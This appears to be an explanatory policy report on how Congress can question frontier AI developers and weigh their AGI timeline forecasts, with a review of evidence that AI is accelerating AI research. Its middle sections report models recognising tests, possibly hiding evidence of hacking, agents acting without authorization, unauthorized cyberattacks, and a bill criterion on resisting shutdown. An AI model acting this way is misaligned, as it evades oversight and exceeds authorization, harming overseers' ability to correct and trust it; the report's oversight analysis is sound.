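# Congressional oversight of frontier AI developers, and how to weigh company testimony about AGI timelines

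## What Congress can require, and what companies mean by AGI

Committees of the United States Congress oversee frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, by questioning them, investigating them and writing rules for them. Leaders of those companies have told lawmakers that systems able to match or exceed people may be only a few years away, and they have proposed rules on that basis. Nobody can check such a forecast on the day of the hearing, so legislators have to decide how far to believe it and what Congress can usefully do in the meantime.

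### The terms, and how a definition moves a date

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Laws usually define frontier models by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train the model. A frontier developer is a company that trains such models. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. No agreed test for it exists, so interpreting a forecast of AGI requires knowing how the speaker defines it. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". An undated page on the company's website, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, describes it more loosely as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans".

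These definitions describe different events. The charter's AGI has to work without close supervision and outperform people at most paid work, which, read literally, includes nursing, driving and construction. A system that outscored nearly everyone on exams but needed a person to set up and check each task might count as "generally smarter" and still fail the charter's test. An executive could therefore tell one committee to expect AGI in 2028 under the looser definition and another to expect it in 2035 under the stricter one (both years are illustrative) without contradicting himself. A committee also cannot assume that an OpenAI witness today has the 2018 text in mind. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) reports that chief executive Sam Altman has since published new principles that put less weight on a future AGI and more on present concerns.

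Superintelligence usually means AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 to ban it. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), lists some of the bill's criteria for superintelligence: the ability to accelerate AI research, to get into secured systems without authorization, and to keep operating when a person tries to shut the system down. None of these requires a system to be smarter than people. Current models write some of their developers' internal code and have carried out unauthorized cyberattacks, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). So a model could plausibly meet parts of the bill's definition years before anyone called it superintelligent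 in the ordinary sense.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems. It is "full" when no human takes part. A claim that it has begun may be true only of the partial kind, so a witness who uses the phrase should say how much of the work people still do.

A timeline is a forecast of when a stated capability will exist, ideally with a probability. OpenAI's charter contains a decent example. It commits the company to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to AGI first, and suggests as a typical trigger "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". This gives a probability and a window, and the charter defines success elsewhere. "AGI may be only a few years away" gives none of these, so a committee that accepts it will have no specific forecast to hold the witness to later.

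### From a briefing to a statute

The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) says that informal contacts and voluntary requests for information make up the larger, mostly unseen part of congressional investigations. The manual deals mainly with oversight of government agencies, but it says its lessons generally apply to private companies too.

Congress's mildest tool is a briefing, a private session in which company staff explain something to members or their aides. A letter is stronger because it puts the questions in writing and makes a refusal visible. Neither compels an answer. Companies often comply at least in part, but the Supreme Court observed in 1927 that volunteered information "is not always accurate or complete".

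A voluntary hearing adds a public record. The witness has accepted an invitation, and members question him in timed turns. Many committees let the chair decide whether to swear in witnesses. Testifying under oath exposes a witness to the perjury statute. He keeps the Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination but, unlike a defendant at trial, has no right to cross-examine others or present his own evidence.

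Committees can also take sworn testimony in private, by deposition. Committee lawyers may ask the questions without a member present. This suits technical inquiries because the engineers who ran a test or saw an incident can answer at length. The House's standing rules give the power to take depositions only to its Oversight Committee. A resolution extended it to nearly all other standing committees for the 2025–26 Congress, so the new House will have to renew that extension if it wants its science or commerce committees to depose company staff.

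A subpoena is a legal order to testify or hand over documents, and the majority party normally controls its use. Most House committee chairs can issue one on their own authority, usually after notifying or consulting the senior minority member. In the Senate, the Congressional Research Service found only two panels whose chairs can act without the senior minority member's consent: the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and its investigations subcommittee. Other Senate chairs who cannot get that consent generally need a committee vote, which a united majority can win. Committees can compel evidence only within their own jurisdiction, and a new select committee has subpoena power only if its chamber grants it. These jurisdictional limits matter for AI because it touches commerce, security, labor and science.

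A company that defies a subpoena faces two main routes of enforcement:

- **Criminal contempt.** The chamber refers the case to the Justice Department. Willful refusal is a misdemeanor with up to a year in prison, but the department claims discretion over whether to prosecute, and a conviction does not necessarily produce the documents.
- **A civil suit.** A court can order compliance and punish further defiance as contempt of court. The Senate has a statute for such suits, and in the 2023–24 Congress it approved one against the chief executive of Steward Health Care, a private hospital company. The House has no equivalent statute and relies on court decisions.

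Each chamber also has an old power to arrest and detain a defiant witness, which neither seems to have used since the 1930s.

A statute is the strongest instrument because it can impose a continuing duty on every frontier developer, including those not suspected of wrongdoing, and can set penalties and assign an agency to enforce them. A subpoena covers only the companies and documents that a committee has thought to ask about. Unlike letters, hearings and subpoenas, a statute needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote of each chamber to override a veto.

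### When a false answer is a crime

Two federal statutes matter most for company testimony. The first, Section 1001 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code (18 U.S.C. 1001), punishes knowing and willful false statements on material matters, even when they are not made under oath. The Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* explains that it applies to any investigation or review under the authority of a committee or office of Congress, consistent with the chamber's rules, so it can cover written replies and staff interviews as well as hearings. A statement is material if it is capable of influencing the body that receives it, even if nobody believed it. The maximum prison sentence is five years, and courts have convicted corporations as well as individuals.

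Section 1001 also punishes concealment, but only where the speaker had a legal duty to disclose. A company that says nothing about a dangerous test result has probably committed no crime under this section unless another law required it to speak. This serious gap is one of the better arguments for disclosure statutes.

Prosecutors use the general perjury statute, 18 U.S.C. 1621, for lies to legislative bodies, according to *Perjury*, a page from the U.S. Department of Justice's archived manual. The statute requires an oath and a material statement that the witness does not believe to be true. It carries the same five-year maximum but is harder to prove. The government needs two witnesses to the falsehood, or one witness and corroborating evidence. The committee must also have had a quorum present when the witness lied, normally two members in the House and one in the Senate. An appeals court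 once reversed a perjury conviction because a Senate committee had not published its rule on that quorum.

Literal truth is a defense to perjury. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer had asked a witness in a bankruptcy case whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. The witness truthfully replied that his company had once had one, concealing that he had had one too. The Supreme Court threw out his perjury conviction and held that the remedy for such answers is the "questioner's acuity".

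A forecast is even harder to prosecute. When a chief executive says that AGI will probably arrive by 2028, only his claims about what he believes and what he bases it on are already true or false. He has lied if he privately expects something else, or if he cites internal tests that showed something else. If 2028 passes without AGI, that alone does not show that he lied. The vagueness of the term also protects him, because courts will not uphold a conviction that rests on a fundamentally ambiguous question, and "When will you have AGI?" is close to being one.

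Promises are a little easier to prosecute than forecasts. The U.S. Department of Justice's *False Statements as to Future Actions*, also archived, treats a promise as a possible false statement if the speaker did not intend to keep it when he made it. "We will delay release if the model fails this test" could fall under that rule. Committees therefore have good reason to spend their time on commitments and on present facts, such as which tests the company ran, what they found, and which forecast the board uses for its own planning, because a prosecutor can build a case on a false answer about any of these.

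A committee can refer a suspected lie to the Justice Department, but the department, not Congress, decides whether to prosecute. The usual time limit for these offenses is five years, so a false statement made in 2027 could still be prosecuted under the president who takes office in 2029.

### Preemption

Preemption occurs when a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. It follows from the constitutional rule that valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law, and Congress can make it broad or narrow. A federal "ceiling" bars states from exceeding the national standard. A "floor" overrides weaker state laws but leaves stricter ones in force.

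Preemption comes up in every federal negotiation over AI because companies want it and only Congress can grant it by statute. A developer that sells one model nationwide would rather meet one standard than many, and lawmakers who want strong federal rules can offer that uniformity in exchange for them. Their opponents answer that Congress moves slowly, and that a weak federal law blocking stricter state rules could leave the public less protected than no federal law. The opponents seem right to the extent that nobody can judge a preemption clause without reading the duties that come with it.

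President Trump has tried to stop states from writing their own AI laws (McQue, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*, 2026), but Congress has not settled whether they can. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Democratic redraft of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on frontier-model safety, would preempt only less strict state laws, and that the bill's Republican co-author has not endorsed the redraft. Pressure from states is likely to grow because Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November.

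### The position in December 2026

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the elections of November 3, 2026, and take them over in January 2027. Lau and colleagues put the margins at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Before the election, Republicans held a narrow House majority and 53 Senate seats, according to Outlook India's *US Midterm Election Results 2026* (2026). Until January, Republicans hold the committee chairs and most of the subpoena power that goes with them.

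The president is still a Republican, and he prefers what he calls "self-policing". In September he and the heads of several large AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal and external safety audits. After the election he said of the new majorities, "I have total veto power, so they have to come to us", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026). He added that he was open to good ideas. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need as many as 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

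No comprehensive federal law governs frontier AI developers. The outgoing Congress largely promoted AI development and declined to pass restrictive legislation, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). Several bills and drafts were circulating in early December, some with bipartisan support, but the Associated Press found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final text. People interpret the veto differently. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees it as an opportunity for a light-touch law. Sanders told McQue that the president "changes his mind every day" and might still be persuaded on safety.

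The new majorities will therefore be able to investigate freely but will have little power to legislate, at a time when the companies' own forecasts are among the main arguments for acting quickly. How much should a company's timeline influence legislators? Which powers would still be useful if AGI arrived sooner than the witness said, or took decades longer?

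## What AI executives and former insiders have told Congress about timelines

Legislators weighing a company's timeline can start with the timelines executives have already given Congress. This testimony begins in 2023, so a few of the predicted dates have passed. It contains fewer proper forecasts than one might expect from the public debate about AGI, and the most specific ones concern something narrower than AGI.

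### The record since 2023

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified under oath to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in May 2023. The chair, Richard Blumenthal, read out Altman's earlier claim that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and asked for his biggest nightmare. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records that Altman answered about jobs and described GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, as good at "tasks, not jobs". Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear. When pressed again, Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world".

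Altman's written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), presents AGI as the reason OpenAI exists but gives no date or probability for it. Marcus, a critic of the industry, offered a number for AGI: "maybe let's say it's 50 years". He gave no argument for that figure, and it deserves no more weight than an executive's guess.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, came much closer to giving a forecast when he testified to the same subcommittee in July 2023, also under oath. He warned that within two to three years AI might supply the missing knowledge for a biological attack. He said "truly autonomous" AI would take longer, though perhaps not much longer. He used these dates to argue for moving chip production to the United States faster, since he thought new factories would take five to seven years.

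The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), also shows that a senator's summary can misrepresent a witness's timeline. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who testified beside Amodei, said in his opening statement that human-level intelligence could be "within a few years or decades". Chairman Blumenthal later told the witnesses that they all agreed superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away". Bengio replied that it could be a few years but could also be a couple of decades, because research is "impossible to predict".

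Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, his first appearance before Congress in two years, according to Fortune (2025). At the Commerce Committee hearing, titled "Winning the AI Race", he and the other executives urged a hands-off approach, according to Lima-Strong (2025) in *Transcript*. In 2023 Altman had suggested licensing the most capable models, but he now called prior government approval "disastrous", according to Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025).

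In his written statement for that hearing, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), Altman called AGI "a weakly defined term". He wrote that OpenAI generally uses it to mean a system that can "tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields". This is a lower bar than the one in OpenAI's charter, which requires a system to be highly autonomous and to outperform people rather than just match them.

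In June 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told the House select committee on China that the company expected extremely powerful systems within about 18 months and truly transformative technology by the end of 2026. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Congress Asks Better Questions* that rhetoric about beating authoritarian states took up most of the hearing, but that some of the questions were excellent.

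Clark's deadline falls this month. He gave no test for "truly transformative", so Anthropic could claim success based on what its models did this year, and a skeptic could deny it on the same evidence. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, seems to think the main change is still ahead. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a 2026 essay addressed to policymakers, he wrote that "powerful AI", his term for something like "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", was likely if current trends continued "for only a year or two longer". Either Anthropic has pushed back its expectations by at least several months, or Clark and Amodei were describing different things.

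According to Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, Amodei had also put powerful AI one or two years away in an essay published early in 2026. The two windows overlap, so he has not contradicted himself, but a forecast can never be tested if its deadline is pushed later each time someone repeats it. The same newsletter quotes Jeffrey Ding, who has studied AI since 2017 and says people around him have always thought AGI was two years away: "It's always two years away from being two years away." This is a fair reason to ask every witness what they forecast last time, but it does not show that the latest forecast is wrong. Ding adds that forecasting technology is very difficult.

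Transformer also compared Amodei's dates with the policies he was asking legislators to pass. California took until September 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's release, to pass a fairly light disclosure law. If powerful AI was a year or two away, the newsletter argued, a plan to start with disclosure and add binding rules later was "dangerously naive". Amodei's proposals thus implied a longer timeline than the dates he gave. The gap has since narrowed. In his later essay, Amodei asks for mandatory outside testing and a government power to block models, arguing that the risks are now concrete enough to regulate. He had also asked the Senate for compulsory tests in 2023.

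Some company testimony in 2026 has been about current AI rather than future systems. In June, a House subcommittee held a hearing on how current AI tools were changing cybersecurity. The witnesses included the head of Google's threat intelligence group (Joyce 2026, *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*) and the director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body (Meserole 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). Current uses of AI suit a hearing better than AGI does because members can ask for the logs and incident reports that support an answer.

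Two former employees of large AI companies spoke to lawmakers in September 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, testified publicly on September 30 and put the chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50% (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 and has warned about AI since, gave a closed briefing.

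| Speaker and date | Capability named | By when | Probability | Could an outsider check it? | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, May 2023 | AGI, as OpenAI's purpose | No date | None | No | Nothing to score |
| Marcus, May 2023 | AGI | "Maybe" 50 years | None | No agreed test | Open |
| Amodei, July 2023 | AI fills in all the missing steps toward a biological attack | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | "Substantial risk" | Only with access to models without safeguards | Unsettled |
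| Amodei, July 2023 | "Truly autonomous" AI | Some time after mid-2026 | None | No agreed test | Open |
| Bengio, July 2023 | Human-level intelligence | A few years to a couple of decades | None | No agreed test | Open |
| Altman, May 2025 | AGI, "a weakly defined term" | No date in the definition | None | No | Nothing to score |
| Clark, June 2025 | Truly transformative technology | End of 2026 | None | No agreed test | Due now; open to dispute |
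| Kokotajlo, September 2026 | Automation of the whole AI research process | End of 2028 | About 50% | Only with company records | Open |
| Hinton, September 2026 | Not public | Not public | Not public | No | Nothing to score |

### Amodei's biology forecast, three years on

Amodei's warning about biological weapons is the best case to examine because it concerns a fairly specific capability and the period it covered has ended. He gave a timeframe of two to three years at the hearing on July 25, 2023, which means between July 2025 and July 2026.

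Amodei (2023) gave the full version in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.*, submitted for the hearing. He wrote that some steps in using biology to cause harm depend on specialized knowledge that is not on Google or in textbooks. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could supply that knowledge, and found that existing systems could fill in some of the steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". He wrote that a "straightforward extrapolation" to systems two to three years later suggested "a substantial risk" that AI would fill in all of them, "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". Many more people might then have the skills to carry out a large biological attack.

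He predicted what AI would make possible if nobody added safeguards, not that an attack would happen, and he put no number on "substantial".

He was less careful when he spoke. The Senate Judiciary Committee's record shows that his opening statement left out the condition about guardrails. In answer to a question, he described the biological risks as "likely to come in 2 to 3 years". "Likely" is much stronger than "a substantial risk", which most people would use for a one-in-five chance. Blumenthal had gone further in his opening remarks, saying that several witnesses put the most severe biological dangers two years away and that it might be less. A committee that wants to hold a witness to a forecast should read the written version back to him and ask whether he stands by it.

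Outsiders could not check the basis for the forecast. Amodei described the study "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered senators private briefings. This was reasonable, since a full account might have helped an attacker, but it left the subcommittee relying on the company's summary of its own unpublished research.

He was more open about the extrapolation. He wrote that the power of an AI system can be roughly measured by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, the speed of those chips and the effectiveness of the algorithms. He said that the number of chips was growing two to five times a year, that chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and that algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Together, these rates multiply to roughly 6 to 20 times a year, which compounds to between about 30 and 8,000 times over two to three years. Because this range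 is so wide, and because he offered no rule for turning it into progress on the steps of making a weapon, the forecast rested largely on Anthropic's judgment.

The earliest evidence of how the prediction turned out came from OpenAI in July 2025, at the start of the window. The company rated its new ChatGPT agent "High" for biological and chemical capability, which roughly means that it could meaningfully help novices create known threats. But OpenAI described the rating as a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the agent had reached that level.

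The most direct test is a randomized laboratory trial published in February 2026. Researchers had 153 novices attempt a series of laboratory tasks, some with access to AI models and the rest with only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

That is about four people against five, too few to show much. A rough calculation from these figures gives a 95% range for the effect of AI from about nine percentage points worse to about six points better. The result is compatible with AI nearly doubling the completion rate or having no effect. The trial is evidence against any claim that mid-2025 models could turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but it doesn't show what the stronger models of 2026 would do. It also measured finished laboratory work, whereas Amodei's forecast was mainly about knowledge, and someone who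 gets every missing fact from a model might still be unable to keep a cell culture alive.

Anthropic's own September 2026 assessment uses two thresholds. CB-1 covers significant help with known chemical or biological weapons for people with basic technical training, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. The company treated CB-1 as applying to its latest models but did not judge that they had crossed CB-2. CB-1 is the relevant threshold for the 2023 forecast, which was about making existing methods accessible to more people.

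Amodei's later writing is a little hard to reconcile with this. In his 2026 essay, he writes that AI's risks are "clearly here", but his example is cybersecurity, and he says biological risks "may soon follow". This does not suggest that the danger he had described to the Senate as likely within two to three years had arrived on schedule.

Amodei's forecast was right about the direction and probably about the urgency. By the time he had named, two leading developers would no longer assume that their models could not give novices serious help, and they saw that possibility as a reason for extra safeguards. Nobody has publicly confirmed that AI can fill in all the missing pieces, or that more people can now carry out a large-scale biological attack. The absence of such an attack does not refute the forecast, because it assumed no safeguards and the companies added some.

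The developers' ratings cannot settle the question. A precautionary rating means that the company could not rule a capability out, which is a much weaker finding than having seen it. Each developer also writes its own thresholds, chooses the tests and decides whether its model has passed, while keeping much of the evidence private for security reasons. A high rating supports the company's warnings and advertises a powerful product, but it also brings expensive safeguards and political trouble, so it is hard to say which way these incentives bias a given rating.

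The trial would be more informative if it were repeated with 2026 models, safeguards removed, more participants and an organizer that does not sell AI. Congress can consult outside experts on this, as a House oversight subcommittee did in December 2025 when it took evidence on AI and biosecurity from a physician at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (Pannu (2025), in *Testimony of Jassi Pannu, MD*). But an outside expert can only assess the forecast properly if a developer lets her use the unrestricted model.

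### Are former employees better witnesses?

Kokotajlo's forecast is the best-formed one in the table. He told a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing toward superintelligence and planned to get there by automating AI research. He said that AI already wrote almost all the code at such companies, and that they were starting to train systems to do the rest of the research process. He and his team thought this "could happen any year now". He presented the 50% figure for the end of 2028 as his personal guess.

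He helpfully separated his own number from the team's view, but the event he forecast is still somewhat vague. He compared the people in an automated company to a board of directors overseeing an all-AI staff. The comparison is useful, but it leaves open how much human work would make the forecast wrong. A single 50% forecast is also almost impossible to score, because either result is consistent with it. A committee would learn more from a list of his past forecasts, with the probabilities he gave at the time. Some forecasting panels expect AGI decades later, though they use demanding definitions and are predicting a different event.

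Much of his testimony does not depend on the date. He argued that it was about to get harder to notice when models misbehave. Models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, so their behavior in tests is a weaker guide to their behavior elsewhere. Developers have learned a fair amount by reading the reasoning that models write out as they work, but he thought this was coming to an end. Models good enough at hacking might also hide the evidence of what they had done. Legislators can ask the companies about each of these problems now without taking a view on 2028.

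He recommended far more transparency and moving computing power away from AI research. He said several groups of OpenAI's agents had acted without authorization, yet METR, an outside evaluation group, had been able to investigate only one incident and had six days on the premises. By the estimates he cited, OpenAI and Anthropic each used about half of their computing power for AI research, and he suggested something like 10%. He expected this change to slow research automation while freeing capacity for safety work and lower prices.

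Kokotajlo told the subcommittee that he resigned from OpenAI partly because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly and partly to speak more freely. He can do that more easily than a current employee because he no longer needs the company's approval or risks losing a promotion.

Other incentives remain, and leaving can create new ones. Kokotajlo now runs a small nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, whose influence depends partly on people taking short timelines seriously. Former staff may still hold shares or be bound by confidentiality agreements. Someone who quit over safety also has a personal stake in having been right to quit. A committee should ask Kokotajlo about money and obligations just as it would ask a chief executive, though these incentives are not a reason to disbelieve him.

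Executives sometimes testify against their own apparent interests. In 2023 Amodei told the Senate that strict testing might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development" and that this might be necessary. His statement deserves some weight because a slowdown would have hurt Anthropic too, though expensive tests may also have favored the company by burdening smaller rivals.

The bigger problem with former insiders is that their knowledge goes out of date. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, so his direct knowledge was about two years old when he testified, and most of today's models did not exist when he left. For the current state of the companies, he relied on outside estimates, METR's investigation and a published statement by Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI. These may well be accurate, but an informed outsider could have cited them too, and his having worked at OpenAI adds little to them.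 The same caution applies to the former employees who appeared before the New York City Council in October, although some had left only recently.

Hinton left Google earlier still, and his authority comes more from his scientific work than from any recent inside knowledge. A speaker can be franker in a closed briefing than on camera, but the public cannot find out which capability he named or what odds he gave, so nobody outside the room can compare his forecast with events. If members intend to rely on the forecast in debate, they should ask him to put it in writing.

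Former employees are most useful on matters that go out of date more slowly, such as who received a warning, what management did about it, which tests the company ran and where it keeps the results. A committee can use their answers to decide which documents to subpoena and which current engineers to depose. Committees should treat former employees' estimates of when AGI will arrive as informed opinion.

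## The claim that AI is automating AI research, checked against other evidence

Most of the short timelines given to Congress assume that AI will take over AI research. If models could do the work of the people who build them, every other capability might arrive sooner. Research automation is easier to check than AGI because it leaves records inside the companies, such as code, experiment logs and computing bills. There is now good evidence that AI does much of the routine work, and fairly good evidence that it has made at least one company faster. The evidence that this acceleration could sustain itself is much weaker, and witnesses can easily move from one of these claims to another.

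### What Anthropic and OpenAI measure

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude, its family of models, "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work that Claude led. Anthropic disclosed that it had used its own models to do the rating.

Such ratings could overstate or understate Claude's role. A model reading a work log might credit Claude with a decision that engineers made in a meeting, or treat a project as human-led just because a person typed the first instruction.

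Even if 26% is accurate, it is a share of work and not a measure of speed. If Claude finished its 26% instantly while people did the other 74% at their old pace, one task after another, the work would take 74% of the original time, a speedup of only about 1.35 times. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has run into it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of that code has become the new constraint. The real speedup could still be larger than 1.35 times, because Claude also helps people with the work they lead.

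In autumn 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted that AI would be able to do intern-level research by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028, according to The Information. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on September 6 that the company had reached the intern goal "according to our measurements". It defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next goal is an automated researcher that still works under human supervision.

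OpenAI supported this claim with usage data. By mid-August, its research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay. These figures show heavy use, but an agent can run for hours on a bad idea, and OpenAI itself warned that overall progress probably won't increase as fast as usage.

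OpenAI's data on completed tasks are more informative. The company used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had done what researchers asked, and found that success rates, which exclude cases where the classifier was uncertain, generally rose between January and July. But people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, and those tasks are well short of "a few days". Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. People still set the priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

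OpenAI can fairly say that it met its deadline. But it also chose the definition of an "intern", took the measurements and announced the result, so a committee should ask whether it wrote down the test before it started measuring.

Anthropic has been more cautious about speed than its 26% figure might suggest. In its August 2026 Risk Report, it said AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In a September system card, the technical document that accompanies a model's release, it again reported no sustained twofold acceleration that it could attribute to AI. A witness who cites the 26% should therefore also have to give the company's estimate of the speed-up.

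### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside check came on November 5, when the evaluation group METR published an assessment based on Anthropic's internal data. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though it received free use of Anthropic's models.

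METR relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that combines results from many benchmarks. It estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks was "around twice" the earlier rate, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

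The estimate depends a good deal on choices in the analysis. Reasonable alternatives gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered it to 1.4. METR said this drop could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports METR's concerns that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

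METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If AI caused 80% of the 0.9 increase over the earlier pace, the AI-driven speed-up was roughly 1.7 times, which is compatible with Anthropic's statement in September that AI had not produced a sustained doubling. The top of METR's interval would put the AI-driven speed-up at about 2.4 times, which is more than a doubling.

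Not everyone at METR reads the result so calmly. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR forecaster Ajeya Cotra's view that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. The estimate is uncertain enough that both positions are defensible, and whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold depends on how the policy's wording accounts for that uncertainty.

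Staff estimates were much higher. Employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier. METR treated these informal Slack polls as very weak evidence, since people answered with little effort and an individual's gain does not carry over to the whole company. Legislators will probably hear such numbers in testimony and should give them little weight.

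METR also found that AI was mainly helping researchers and not making most advances on its own, but saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the following 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion.

The public cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to verify, but thought that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would give rivals a roadmap. This is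 a decent reason to keep the evidence from the public, but a much weaker reason to keep it from a congressional committee that can read it in confidence.

### Whether agents can do the research themselves

METR measured how fast a company with thousands of capable people was moving. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested what AI can do without those people. The researchers gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents could not have memorized the answers because the papers were not yet public.

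Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running AI models, separate credit for computing experiments and full access to the web. Its goal was to write a paper good enough for a top conference. The original authors gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1 on the conference's scale, which runs from 1 ("strong reject") to 6 ("strong accept").

The agents did the engineering well. They repaired computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled finished manuscripts. People intervened only to patch a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Twelve of the study's collaborators made predictions beforehand, and nine of the eleven who answered the engineering question expected errors that the agents could not resolve.

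The agents' judgment was poor. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours on the basis of small experiments, and both finished with more than half their model budget unspent. AI reviewers of their drafts raised many of the objections that the human experts made later, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. When the team repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, that agent failed in much the same ways.

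Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the submissions, and they had already answered the same questions their own way, which might have made them harsher. Some of the study's leaders, including Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, have argued for years that AI will transform society gradually, and the result suits their views. But they published the reviews and most of the underlying material, and papers this weak would probably have failed with friendlier graders too.

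A bigger problem with using the study to dismiss short timelines is that AI companies may not need much open-ended research. A lot of progress comes from raising the score on a known measure, which agents already do well, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge they do not know how much frontier development is of that kind. Companies have also released stronger models since. The study is good evidence that agents could not replace researchers in mid-2026, and it fits METR's finding that AI mainly assists researchers.

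### Whether the acceleration feeds itself

The most alarming forecasts require each improvement in AI to make the next one come faster, whereas a company could double its pace once and then continue at the new speed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls this self-sustaining acceleration and defines it as AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as staff or training compute. Tom Cunningham and one of his coauthors work at METR, so the paper and METR's assessment are not fully independent of each other.

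They model a loop. Better algorithms produce more capable models, and more capable models help researchers find better algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself only if a gain grows as it goes round the loop, which happens when the product of three quantities exceeds one:

return to research × research gain per unit of capability × capability gain from better algorithms > 1

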